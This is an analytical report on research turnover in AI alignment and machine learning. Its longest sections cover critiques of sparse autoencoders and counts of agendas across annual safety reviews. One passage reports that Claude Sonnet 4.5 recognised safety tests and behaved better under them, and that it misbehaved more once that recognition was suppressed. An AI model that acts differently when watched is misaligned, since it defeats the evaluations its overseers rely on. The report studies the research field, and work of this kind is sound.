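After these results, Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs. They called their own experiment disheartening but not enough reason by itself to change course. They also cited AxBench, Kantamneni and colleagues' results, and a failed attempt to use SAEs for unlearning. The few SAE successes backed by good comparisons mostly involved unusual or artificial tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns used to search text).

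SAEs also had problems of their own, such as *feature absorption*, in which a general feature stays inactive on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. An SAE with features for "animal" and "dog" may activate only "dog" when a text mentions a dog, because leaving "animal" inactive reduces the sparsity penalty. Someone using the "animal" feature to find texts about animals would then miss texts about dogs.

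Smith and colleagues expected to keep using SAEs for some purposes. But they doubted that SAEs would transform interpretability, and suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

This evidence is persuasive partly because the people who produced it had good reason to hope for a different result. DeepMind had built Gemma Scope, and Kantamneni's team wanted SAEs to succeed. But the tests were not fully independent. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the DeepMind test and Kantamneni's paper. AxBench and DeepMind both used SAEs from Gemma Scope, so any flaw in those SAEs could have affected both results.

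### Did the tests ask the right question?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that probing experiments don't test whether SAEs break activations down correctly. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because a classifier that uses only a few concepts won't necessarily be more accurate on unfamiliar examples. The DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent was an important use in its own right, and that such a large gap suggested the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts.

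Marks preferred tasks in which a person examines the features and removes the irrelevant ones. In one such task, a program has to recognise people's professions from their biographies, but every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man, so the program may learn to detect gender instead. Marks and his colleagues removed the features related to gender without needing any examples of male nurses or female professors. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks conceded that the task had been easier than he thought, but he still expected interpretability to help where the unwanted concept is harder to delete.

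### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because the feature labels were poor. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they looked for a tag that matched the posts in which the feature was active, and kept the 50 best matches. They then repeated the AxBench steering test on one of the Gemma 2 models.

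With these labels, steering with SAE features did about as well as LoRA on several forums, and much better than in AxBench, but still worse than prompting. In AxBench, LoRA scored only a little over half as high as prompting on that model, so matching LoRA still leaves a large gap with prompting.

The comparison also favoured SAEs in some ways. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the most promising features, while AxBench had sampled concepts from the whole list. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests the concepts were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs labelled examples, although a main attraction of SAEs was that they could find concepts without any. Their results still show that some SAE features correspond to recognisable concepts and affect what the model writes. They see this mainly as a benefit for research, since they consider steering with features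 a kind of controlled damage to the model.

### Improved variants

Researchers also tried to fix SAEs by changing their design. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, which use a modified loss and seemed to reduce feature absorption substantially. But for years researchers had mostly judged new designs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. Kantamneni's team warned in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that better scores on this measure may not make SAEs more useful for practical tasks.

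*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. In the conference version, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. The example of cats, algebra and Paris shows how this is possible. An SAE that never learned the direction for Paris could still reconstruct the activations perfectly by combining the directions for cats and algebra.

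The percentages may not apply to language models, because artificial data may differ from real activations in important ways. But Paulo and Belrose found a related problem in a paper for a 2026 conference: SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, so they can't all have found the one correct list of concepts inside a model, if there is one.

### Discovering the unexpected

Researchers can only train a linear probe for a concept they have already thought of, so defenders of SAEs often recommend them for discovery. SAEs were useful in this way early in DeepMind's experiment, when one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests turned out to be a feature for question marks. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a probe could have scored well from the punctuation alone. The team corrected this and other differences before the main test, and linear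 probes later beat the SAEs on the corrected data.

Simpler methods could sometimes do this job too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the texts a linear probe scored highest. Marks and colleagues challenged researchers to find a hidden objective in a language model. SAEs helped, but so did searching the training data for passages with similar meanings.

In the discussion with Marks, one participant compared SAEs to clustering, a standard way to sort unlabeled data into groups. Clusters can suggest hypotheses even if they aren't the true categories. Suggesting hypotheses is a sensible use for SAEs, but it is much less than the complete list of concepts that many researchers had hoped for. Marks agreed that people who had hoped for such a list should be disappointed. He had never shared that hope, because he thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful,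 a rough version should be useful already.

### Pragmatic interpretability

By the end of 2025, DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) proposed starting with a safety problem and choosing a measurable task that would show progress on it. They recommended "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing a more complicated method only if these fail.

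The team described their own work on SAEs in 2024 as a warning. They said they had made "significant tactical errors" by measuring reconstruction instead of performance on useful tasks. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, they felt they had learned little about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable. Joshua Engels, who co-authored the retrospective, had also helped lead the probing study that influenced the team's decision.

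Their favourite example of the new approach came from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0 percent of cases, but it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) emphasised that this simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

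Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter argued that nobody could have predicted the practical benefits of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that requiring a plan for impact discourages fundamental discoveries. A forum essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that if researchers judge interpretability by its scores against methods that ignore a model's internals, they will keep whatever scores well rather than what helps people understand the model. Another commenter thought the disappointment had been foreseeable and blamed excessive deference to a leading researcher. That would make the popularity of SAEs a case of imitation, but the commenter offered no evidence of why people had chosen to work on them.

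### Who still works on SAEs

Research on SAEs continued after DeepMind's decision. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the new approach and lists three outputs from it. The same review gives higher numbers of both for sparse coding, the category that includes SAEs. In 2026, academic groups, including Jørgensen and Hansen in Denmark and Korznikov and colleagues, were still testing SAEs and trying to improve them.

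No single new method has replaced SAEs. Researchers can detect known concepts and steer models towards them using linear probes, difference in means or prompting, all of which are simpler than SAEs. DeepMind's team planned to study how further training changes a model, and to examine models deliberately trained to deceive.

Other researchers extended the idea behind SAEs. A *transcoder*, for example, also uses a wide, mostly inactive code, but it predicts a layer's output from its input, so researchers can trace how one feature leads to another. People who replied to Marks praised work on *cross-layer transcoders*, which do this across several layers. Smith and colleagues had also expressed doubts about transcoders, so switching to them from SAEs would change the design without answering all the criticism. Some newer tools describe activations in sentences, but "The Pragmatic Interpretability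 Trap" warns that these descriptions may include reasoning that never took place in the model.

### The wider topic kept growing

While researchers were questioning SAEs, mechanistic interpretability as a whole grew quickly. Khanbayov and Kurban counted papers with that label at five conferences, and their totals imply these shares:

| Year | Mechanistic interpretability papers | All papers | Share |
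|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 0.51% |

In 2025 the label appeared at only three of the five conferences. The counts are small, but they rose almost eightfold in two years, while the total number of papers rose 63 percent.

This growth doesn't show that researchers ignored the criticism. They submit conference papers months in advance, so they wrote some of the 2025 papers before the tests came out. Critical papers also add to a topic's count, as they did in architecture search. And the label covers many methods, so a researcher who switches from SAEs to linear probes can still use the same label. A count of papers on SAEs alone might look quite different.

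The evidence for 2026 is thinner. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 13,400 papers that had attracted attention on Hugging Face, and placed mechanistic interpretability on a stable "plateau". But this was the default category for topics that met none of the conditions for rising, falling or recovering. The data also cover only 2 to 3 percent of the papers on arXiv, chosen partly by popularity, so the topic could have plateaued in this sample while still growing at the conferences.

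## Does alignment research turn over faster or slower than machine learning?

Most of the cases so far stand out because enthusiasm for them faded or prominent researchers gave up on them, at least for a while, so they can't show how often topics fall out of favor. Measuring that requires figures for whole fields, including the many topics that never became famous.

### Topics at five machine learning conferences

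Khanbayov and Kurban have the broadest figures, drawn from 80,814 conference papers. Of the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022, 30, including diffusion models, at least tripled their yearly paper count in one or more of the next three years.

The conferences had 2.27 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic whose paper count tripled over that period increased its share of papers by only about a third.

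In 2022, 52 of the other 193 topics showed Khanbayov and Kurban's warning signs for a surge, which included fast recent growth, but most of them then levelled off. Federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 count. Offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded data instead of by acting, peaked at only 1.6 times its 2022 count. By that peak, its share of conference papers had fallen by 29 percent since 2022 if the peak came in 2025, or risen by 15 percent if it came in 2023, when the conferences were smaller.

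The number of papers on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, grew every year. Including sub-topics, it rose from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, nearly nine times as many, but the share of all papers rose only from 5.6 to 6.1 percent.

The methods within reinforcement learning changed much faster. Among the popular papers Du and colleagues analysed, about a quarter of those on reinforcement learning in mid-2024 mentioned RLHF, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. By early 2025, about 65 percent mentioned GRPO, an algorithm that became popular for training models to reason, and mentions of RLHF were declining. A broad topic can therefore look permanent while researchers replace its main methods within a year.

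Computer vision has a similar example. The number of CVPR conference papers on neural radiance fields, a method for representing three-dimensional scenes, peaked at 31 in 2023. Gaussian splatting, another method for representing such scenes, emerged there in 2024 and reached about 38 papers in 2025. Many researchers changed methods within two years but kept working on the same problem.

Muntakim and colleagues found falling activity in several classical machine learning topics between 2019 and 2024. Because they aimed to sample about the same number of papers from each field every year, these declines are closer to declines in share than in count. Neither they nor Khanbayov and Kurban, who counted surges rather than disappearances, report what fraction of all topics became inactive, so their papers don't provide a survival rate for machine learning.

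### A half-life of one month

Du and colleagues measured turnover by the month instead of the year. They included every topic with at least 15 papers and four active months between May 2023 and April 2026. The median topic took eight months to reach its peak share and one month to fall to half of it. A few topics declined more slowly. For example, instruction tuning had a half-life of seven months, and 3D reconstruction had a half-life of six.

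By that standard, every alignment agenda would look remarkably durable. But small topics can easily have such a short half-life by chance.

Suppose 15 papers on a topic appear over ten months, each equally likely to come out in any month, and the field publishes the same total number of papers every month. Interest in the topic is constant, but the busiest month will usually have three or four of these papers, compared with an average of 1.5.

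- If the busiest month has four papers, the other 11 fall in the remaining nine months. The month after the peak then has nearly a 90 percent chance of having two papers or fewer.
- If the busiest month has three, the month after it has about a 60 percent chance of having at most one.

In both cases the topic's share has probably halved in a month, even though nobody has lost interest in it. When the starting point is the busiest month, the next month is almost certain to be lower.

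Large topics don't have this problem. Large language models, for example, had 1,819 papers in 35 months, or about 52 a month, and chance typically changes a monthly count of that size by about seven. But a median gives a topic with 15 papers as much weight as one with 1,819.

The labels are another source of noise. A language model writes a free-form description of each paper, and each month it sorts these descriptions into about 20 groups. A topic can appear to shrink because the model labeled it differently that month. Some AI topics probably do fade quickly, but the one-month figure is not a sound baseline for research agendas that people pursue for years.

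### Safety papers at conferences

For alignment, the closest equivalent to these counts is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which analysed 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. It mainly examined whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities, but it also sorted the safety papers by topic. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the papers analysed for each year.

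The mix of topics changed a great deal. Multiplying each topic's share by the yearly totals gives approximate numbers of papers, and dividing those by all conference papers gives a share comparable to the ones for machine learning:

| Topic | Share of safety papers, 2020 → 2025 | Approximate papers, 2020 → 2025 | Share of all papers, 2020 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 17.6% → 0.6% | 6 → 8 | 0.09% → 0.04% |
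| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% → 32.5% | 19 → 417 | 0.27% → 2.07% |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluation | 18% → 60% | 6 → 769 | 0.09% → 3.8% |

The number of agent foundations papers at the conferences went from about six in the first year to about eight in the last, although Silva and Oduro write that the topic "almost disappeared". They found 37 over the whole period, which leaves about 23 for the four years in between, or roughly six a year. The topic's share of safety papers fell by about 97 percent because the rest of safety research grew enormously.

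Interpretability's share of safety research also fell, but the number of interpretability papers grew about 22-fold. Their share of all conference papers rose almost eightfold.

The 2020 figures are also very imprecise. With only 34 safety papers that year, moving one paper between topics changes a share by three percentage points. Six papers out of 34 are compatible with an underlying share anywhere from about 8 to 34 percent. Silva and Oduro mark years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable. Even from 8 percent, the drop to 0.6 percent would be large, but its size is too uncertain to calculate a precise half-life.

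A language model sorted the papers using only their titles and abstracts. Silva and Oduro had a second model repeat the work on a sample. The two models agreed on the broad topic for 85 percent of papers, and they agreed equally often on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count. Much of that second agreement could have come from chance, because most papers qualified. One of the researchers then examined the 34 disputed papers and sided with the original model on 29.

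Their definition of safety affects the results more than these errors do. They count attacks on language models as safety research, but put attacks on image classifiers in a separate category for reliability. Researchers who moved from altered photographs to jailbreaks therefore entered the safety count without changing the problem they worked on, so some of the growth in attacks and defences comes from relabelling. Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition in *Mind the Gap!* (2026). Silva and Oduro's first screening counted as safety only 27 percent of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified that way.

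Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, preprints, industry reports and forum posts. They found only two papers on *control* in six years. Control means getting useful work from an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The 2025 edition of the annual review of technical AI safety lists 22 outputs on control for that year alone. Work on agent foundations also appears largely on forums, so conference papers can't show whether the topic as a whole grew or shrank.

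### Matching the agendas of 2023 with those of 2025

The annual review covers forum posts and preprints as well as conference papers. It began in 2023 as a list of every alignment and safety agenda its editors had heard of that had at least one person working on it. Introducing that edition, Gavin wrote that the live agendas, except for very broad labels, had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. He wondered whether the same would be true in 2028, and suspected that a couple of agendas would still be around.

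The 2023 list is useful for measuring survival because the editors drew it up before anyone knew which agendas would last. The following comparison with the 2025 edition is this report's own count. It leaves out the section on laboratories that pursue many agendas at once, and two short notes that don't describe a particular agenda. It also treats two entries on activation engineering as one. That leaves 48 entries:

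| Outcome by 2025 | Number | Entries in 2023, with new names after the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Continued under the same or nearly the same name | 12 | Capability evaluations; red-teaming; concept-based interpretability; causal abstractions; activation engineering; developmental interpretability; control; mild optimisation; supervising AIs improving AIs; learning-theoretic agenda; behaviour alignment theory; natural abstractions |
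| Renamed, with its own entry and much the same aim | 9 | Model anomalies → model psychopathology; ambitious mechanistic interpretability → reverse engineering; prosaic alignment → iterative alignment; safety scaffolds → safeguards; indirect deception monitoring → lie and deception detectors; externalised reasoning oversight → chain-of-thought monitoring; social-instinct AGI → brainlike-AGI safety; reward learning → assistance games; ARC Theory → heuristic explanations |
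| Merged into a broader or neighbouring entry | 14 | Open agency architecture and provably safe systems → guaranteed-safe AI; DeepMind scalable alignment and Anthropic–NYU oversight → debate; causal foundations and understanding optimisation → agent foundations; CLR and FOCAL (two groups studying cooperation) → theory for aligning multiple AIs; language model interactions → tools for aligning multiple AIs; hierarchical agency → "aligning what?"; OpenAI Superalignment → black-box "make AI solve it"; measuring unfamiliar inputs → reinforcement learning safety; Redwood's anomaly detection → heuristic explanations; EleutherAI interpretability → developmental interpretability |
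| Absent | 13 | Leap; Levoso's algorithm interpretability; imitation learning; concept extrapolation; cyborgism; Elicit; cognitive emulation; QACI; the sharp left turn; shard theory; boundaries; disempowerment formalism; performative prediction |

Some entries are easy to match between the two editions. Both describe prosaic or iterative alignment as nudging base models by optimising their output. The 2023 editors had even hoped that open agency architecture would merge with provably safe systems. Both are plans to let an AI system act only when there is strong evidence that the action is safe.

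A strict rule counts an agenda as surviving only if it still has its own entry, under the old name or a new one. A lenient rule also counts merged agendas. With two years between the lists, the yearly drop rate is 1 − √S:

| Rule | Survivors | Survival rate S | Yearly drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 21 of 48 | 44% | 34% |
| Lenient | 35 of 48 | 73% | 15% |

If these rates stayed constant for five years, about 6 of the 48 agendas would survive under the strict rule and about 22 under the lenient one. Gavin expected a couple to survive, which is fewer than either figure. But the rates may not stay constant, because the weakest agendas probably disappear first.

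The merged category involves the most judgement. Hierarchical agency, for example, was one group's attempt to model agents made of smaller agents, and the 2025 entry on the subject also covers institutions and economic systems. If three of the 14 mergers were really disappearances, the lenient drop rate would rise from 15 to 18 percent.

An agenda can also be absent while people are still working on it. The editors moved agendas with no public output in 2025 to a separate list, and they sometimes miss things. They initially left the work on social instincts out of the 2024 edition, and restored it after its author, Steve Byrnes, mentioned the omission in the comments.

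### A new way of sorting the field

The editors also reorganised the list in 2025. According to that edition's *Methodology* page, they replaced the main division, between understanding and controlling models, with one between black-box methods, which work from a model's behaviour, and white-box methods, which examine its internals. They also split and merged many agendas and made the entries "less charisma-based", meaning the entries relied less on who was doing the work and more on the type of solution.

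This change should mostly affect entries named after a person, team or organisation, of which there were 18 in 2023. Only four of these survive under the strict rule, compared with 17 of the other 30. Without the 18, the strict drop rate falls from 34 to 25 percent a year, while the lenient rate stays at about 14 percent. Much of the apparent turnover under the strict rule therefore comes from how the editors sorted the work. The lenient rate depends much less on this, though it may miss agendas that really ended.

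Tracking agendas by name can be misleading. None of the three alignment agendas described in earlier sections had an entry under its own name in 2023. The editors listed early work on sparse autoencoders under mechanistic interpretability, and a debate paper under the Anthropic–NYU collaboration. By 2025, sparse coding, debate and agent foundations had their own entries. A comparison by name alone would make agent foundations look new in 2025, eleven years after MIRI published it.

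The 2025 edition has about 70 agendas, and roughly 40 of them have no counterpart among the 48 from 2023. Additions outnumbered disappearances by about three to one. Some additions are real, such as work on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave more generally. Others come from a wider search and finer categories, since the editors included about 800 links, compared with about 200 in 2023, and divided evaluations into around a dozen entries. They estimate that the field grows by about 20 percent a year, so it can add many agendas without dropping old ones.

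### Small agendas disappear most often

The agendas that disappeared were mostly tiny. The 2023 edition estimates the number of full-time researchers for 34 of the 48 entries, counting the combined entry on activation engineering once:

| Estimated researchers in 2023 | Entries | Absent in 2025 | Yearly drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 or fewer | 22 | 10 | 26% |
| 7 or more | 12 | 1 | 4% |

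The one larger agenda that disappeared was cognitive emulation, with about 11 researchers, in which the company Conjecture tried to build AI that reasons roughly as people do. Performative prediction had one person and $33,200 in funding, and studied how to stop AI systems from influencing events to make their own predictions come true. The disempowerment formalism had two people and $60,300. In a university, either of these two smaller agendas might have been a student's project, and nobody would have noticed a change in the field when it ended.

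These staffing figures are guesses by editors who warned that the list probably contained more than ten errors. One more disappearance among the larger agendas would double that group's drop rate to about 9 percent. The gap between the two groups is still wide enough to matter, because Khanbayov and Kurban's 223 machine learning topics each had at least ten papers in 2022 at conferences that reject most submissions. An agenda with one or two researchers would almost never qualify. Comparing all 48 alignment entries with those topics would make turnover in alignment look faster because the alignment list includes much smaller efforts.

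### The seven cases by date

The individual cases are another way to compare speeds. The table gives calendar years, with years since the founding paper in brackets. A serious setback is a published result, or a judgement by the main researchers, that undermined the topic's central promise.

| Topic | Founding paper | First serious setback | Main group's departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Methods in machine learning** | | | |
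| Capsule networks | 2017 | 2021: simpler networks do better on most tests (4) | 2021: Hinton proposes a design without routing (4) |
| GANs | 2014 | 2021: diffusion models overtake them (7) | No single main group |
| Neural architecture search | 2016 | 2019: random search does nearly as well (3) | No clear date |
| **Methods in alignment** | | | |
| Debate | 2018 | 2020: obfuscated arguments (2) | After 2020, but only in part; work resumes by 2023 |
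| Sparse autoencoders | 2023 | 2025: simpler methods do better (2) | 2025: DeepMind's team lowers their priority (2) |
| **Problem in machine learning** | | | |
| Adversarial robustness | About 2013 | 2018: an audit defeats most of nine defences (5) | None by 2026 |
| **Problem in alignment** | | | |
| Agent foundations | 2014 | 2024: MIRI doubts it will produce significant results in time (10) | 2024: MIRI parts with its team (10) |

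The three machine learning methods had their first setbacks after three, four and seven years, and the two alignment methods each had theirs after two. This is only weak evidence that alignment methods turn over faster, because the two alignment methods would be the quickest of the five one time in ten if the order were random. The way the cases were selected could weaken it further.

Sparse autoencoders count as a case of decline only because their first setback came by 2026. Their founding paper dates from 2023, so their interval could not have been longer than three years. A similar method that meets its first setback in 2030 isn't in the table yet. GANs, which date from 2014, had time to last seven years. Comparing older and newer methods that have declined will therefore tend to make the newer ones look short-lived.

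The intervals also depend on which paper is counted as the founding one. Sparse autoencoders appeared in lecture notes in 2011, and Hinton and two colleagues proposed an early version of capsules the same year. Starting from 2011 gives intervals of 14 years for sparse autoencoders and 10 for capsules, which reverses their order. The later starting dates are more sensible for studying a wave of popularity, but the resulting intervals measure how long the wave lasted rather than how long the idea did. The interval for GANs is equally sensitive to the choice of setback. Lucic and colleagues found in 2017 that none of the newer variants consistently beat the original, but that was a setback for the variants more than for GANs themselves. Counting it would shorten the interval from seven years to three.

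Researchers' departures are even harder to compare. GANs and architecture search had so many users that no group's departure could end them. Debate lost some of its researchers, but Irving kept working on it. DeepMind's team was a major developer of sparse autoencoders, but it hadn't started the recent wave of work on them, and other groups continued that work. Only capsule networks and agent foundations had a central group whose change of direction is reasonably clear, and they are hard to compare because capsule networks are a method and agent foundations is a problem.

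The order is reversed for problems, since agent foundations went ten years before a serious setback and adversarial robustness about five. This is weak evidence about the two fields, because there is only one case from each and the setbacks differ in kind. Anyone could test a defence against altered images within days, but no experiment could show that a mathematical theory of agency had failed. The ten-year figure also leaves out MIRI's 2020 verdict that a project had "largely failed", which concerned its later, private research. Counting that as the first setback would shorten the interval for agent foundations to six years, close to the figure for robustness.

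After these checks, the evidence does not show that alignment research turns over faster or slower than machine learning. Alignment's methods seem to run into trouble sooner, but the sample is tiny and includes a case too recent to have lasted long. Its agendas seem to disappear quickly from the annual lists, but mostly when they have only a handful of researchers or when the editors change the categories. The evidence does not show that the two fields turn over at the same speed either, because there is no yearly drop rate for machine learning to compare with alignment's 15 or 34 percent. Khanbayov and Kurban have released their topic counts, which could be used to calculate how many of the 223 topics from 2022 were still active in 2025. A fair comparison would use only alignment agendas of similar size and count renamed and merged topics the same way in both fields.

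## Why topics were dropped in the two fields

The seven topics lost followers or momentum for different reasons. In this table, an insider is someone who had already developed or promoted the topic.

| Topic | What ended or interrupted it | Who produced the decisive evidence or judgement | Did those who left explain why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks | Simpler networks did better on most of the original tests | Outsiders | Not prominently; Hinton proposed a different design |
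| GANs | Diffusion models produced more varied images and were easier to train | Developers of the rival method | No; users switched one by one |
| Neural architecture search | Random search did nearly as well, and one standard architecture spread | Researchers who had not invented the methods they tested | No clear statement |
| Adversarial robustness | Work continues, but stronger attacks overcame most defences | Specialists in attacks, working on the same problem | Few left; Carlini described the lack of progress |
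| Agent foundations | MIRI's leaders stopped expecting significant results in time | Insiders | Yes, though the results of MIRI's private projects stayed secret |
| Debate | Nobody could stop obfuscated arguments | Insiders | Yes, in a detailed report |
| Sparse autoencoders | Simpler methods did better in the main tests | Insiders and outsiders | Yes, DeepMind's team did |

In all three alignment cases, people who had worked on the topic played a leading part in dropping it and publicly explained why. Outsiders supplied the evidence against the three machine learning methods, and most users abandoned them without comment. Researchers who stop writing GAN papers aren't expected to announce it, but MIRI had donors to answer to, and DeepMind's team had released a collection of sparse autoencoders for other people to use.

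The alignment cases are also well known partly because insiders wrote about them. A two-person project can end without any public statement, so the three cases don't show that alignment researchers are usually this open.

Four differences between the fields might explain why topics end as they do. Machine learning has more shared benchmarks, alignment depends on fewer employers and funders, alignment researchers worry about how much time is left, and researchers in the two fields may need to make different choices to advance their careers.

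### Shared benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a standard task with a score that researchers accept. Where one exists, everyone can see when a rival method scores better. GANs fit this explanation best. Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model had a clearly better FID than BigGAN, so GAN users could see the improvement for themselves.

A shared benchmark helps researchers decide whether to drop a topic only if someone uses it to make a fair comparison. Architecture search researchers shared CIFAR-10 from the start, but it took three years for anyone to compare the leading methods carefully with random search. Capsule networks gained their early reputation from a benchmark on which Sabour and colleagues had compared them with a weak conventional network.

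Whether a topic has an agreed score seems to depend more on the task than on the field. In alignment, researchers can measure how well sparse autoencoders detect harmful requests and how often the judge of a debate reaches the right verdict. Agent foundations has no such test, but adversarial robustness has also largely lacked an agreed score since researchers moved from altered images to jailbreaks.

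A score that researchers agree on can also mislead them, as reconstruction accuracy did for sparse autoencoders. Benchmarks help explain why the evidence against some topics was so clear, but they don't clearly distinguish the two fields.

### A few employers and funders

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, at 67 organisations. The five largest employ about 30 percent of them, led by Britain's AI Security Institute with 50 and Anthropic with 40.

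Some topics are much more concentrated than this. The list includes 18 agent foundations researchers, counting MIRI's former team. MIRI employed ten of them, so its decision to end that work removed more than half. Anthropic is the largest employer in the interpretability category, with 40 of the 122 people listed, so two-thirds would remain if it stopped.

These numbers are one person's guesses, based on team pages and publications, and several readers thought the ones for AI companies were too low. If Anthropic had twice as many interpretability researchers as listed, its share would be about half. The agent foundations count probably misses people who work alone.

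Funding is more concentrated than staff. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving donated about $409 million in 2025, and the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, donated $60 million. Coefficient accounts for roughly 70 percent of the listed donations. The list leaves out what AI companies spend on their own research, and it may count some money twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient may become less dominant in 2026, when Manifund expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $200 million from Longview. But Coefficient has set aside $1 billion that year for catastrophic risks in general.

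One funder's decision can greatly change an agenda's prospects. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution equals almost half the $351 million Coefficient says it committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Funders can also withdraw support for reasons unrelated to research. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund cancelled a grant recommendation to John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, because it objected to his public statements.

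Very small agendas have more funding options. The same fund lets about 40 people approve quick grants, with a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 per person. One or two researchers with a project may need to convince only one of these people.

Concentration explains well why agent foundations was dropped, but MIRI made that decision as an employer, not a funder, and it wasn't short of money. Research on sparse autoencoders continued after DeepMind's team gave them lower priority, and research on debate stalled for technical reasons. None of the three cases shows a funder ending an agenda, though Coefficient's grant may help debate and agent foundations grow again.

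An organisation's opinion can influence people outside it. One researcher whom MIRI had supported wrote that when MIRI declared defeat, many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed. This resembles an informational cascade, but it is one person's impression, and readers could have agreed after examining MIRI's published reasons. Soares and Yudkowsky, whose pessimism led MIRI to part with the team, now also advise other funders as two of the 15 evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme that expects to give about $45 million in its first round.

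### Beliefs about how much time remains

MIRI's leaders thought that agent foundations was progressing too slowly to help before powerful AI arrived. Suppose an agenda has a 5 percent chance each year of producing what it promises. Its chance of succeeding within *n* years is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 37 percent for nine years and 79 percent for thirty. Someone who changes their forecast from thirty years to nine will think much less of the agenda, even if they have learned nothing new about the research.

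Machine learning researchers rarely argue this way. A method that takes thirty years to mature is still useful then, unless something better has appeared. Sabour and colleagues thought capsules might need many small insights before they overtook convolutional networks, and nobody objected that the insights would come too late.

But even in alignment, a deadline was decisive in only one of the three cases. Barnes and Christiano turned to other approaches because they couldn't stop obfuscated arguments, and Smith and colleagues mainly cited test results when they lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders.

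Optimism can also make people leave. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes a researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Transformer itself argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Agendas can therefore lose people who think alignment is nearly finished as well as people who think it is too hard to finish in time, and neither kind of departure tests the agenda itself.

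### Careers and status

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and deep learning soon displaced many of the statistical methods that machine learning researchers had built their careers on. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) examines how those researchers responded. It covers 5,359 scientists who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, and tracks their papers at the two conferences until 2022.

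The study measured each scientist's *persistence* on a scale from 0 to 100, using a language model to compare the titles and abstracts of each year's papers with those of the scientist's earlier papers. The average score was about 41. It measured impact by how a paper's citations ranked among all papers from the same conference and year. Its statistical model compared scientists with themselves in other years, and adjusted for collaborators and the previous year's performance.

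After 2013, ten extra points of persistence were associated with about 0.28 more papers a year but a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower. The gap in citation rank was close to zero until 2015, then grew to about 2.8 points by 2022. Researchers who kept to familiar work therefore published more, and for several years they lost too little in citations to have much reason to change.

Established researchers changed direction more slowly, especially those who published a lot. One additional paper in the previous year was associated with persistence 3.2 points higher, while a move from the bottom of the citation ranking to the top was associated with an increase of only 1.5 points. Members of long-standing teams also changed direction less. Bao and colleagues point out that this reluctance to change may be rational, because the most productive scientists had the most output to lose.

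The loss of impact is modest, and its cause is uncertain. Falling interest in the scientists' topics explained about a fifth of the loss. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of scientists with similar careers before 2013, the more persistent ones published 0.84 more papers a year, but their citation rank was only about one point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Persistence also means similarity to one's own past work rather than loyalty to old methods, so someone who worked on neural networks in 2005 and never stopped would count as persistent.

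No comparable study exists for alignment. In the cases here, several established people gave up their own topics quickly. Soares and Yudkowsky stopped supporting an agenda that MIRI had founded, DeepMind's team moved away from a method it had spent a year scaling up, and Hinton replaced the routing in capsule networks after four years, though Irving stayed with debate. The people who switched may be unusual, since a famous researcher or the head of an institute can change direction without finding a new job. But the main reward for persistence in machine learning, a steady supply of papers at selective conferences, is probably weaker for researchers who publish on forums.

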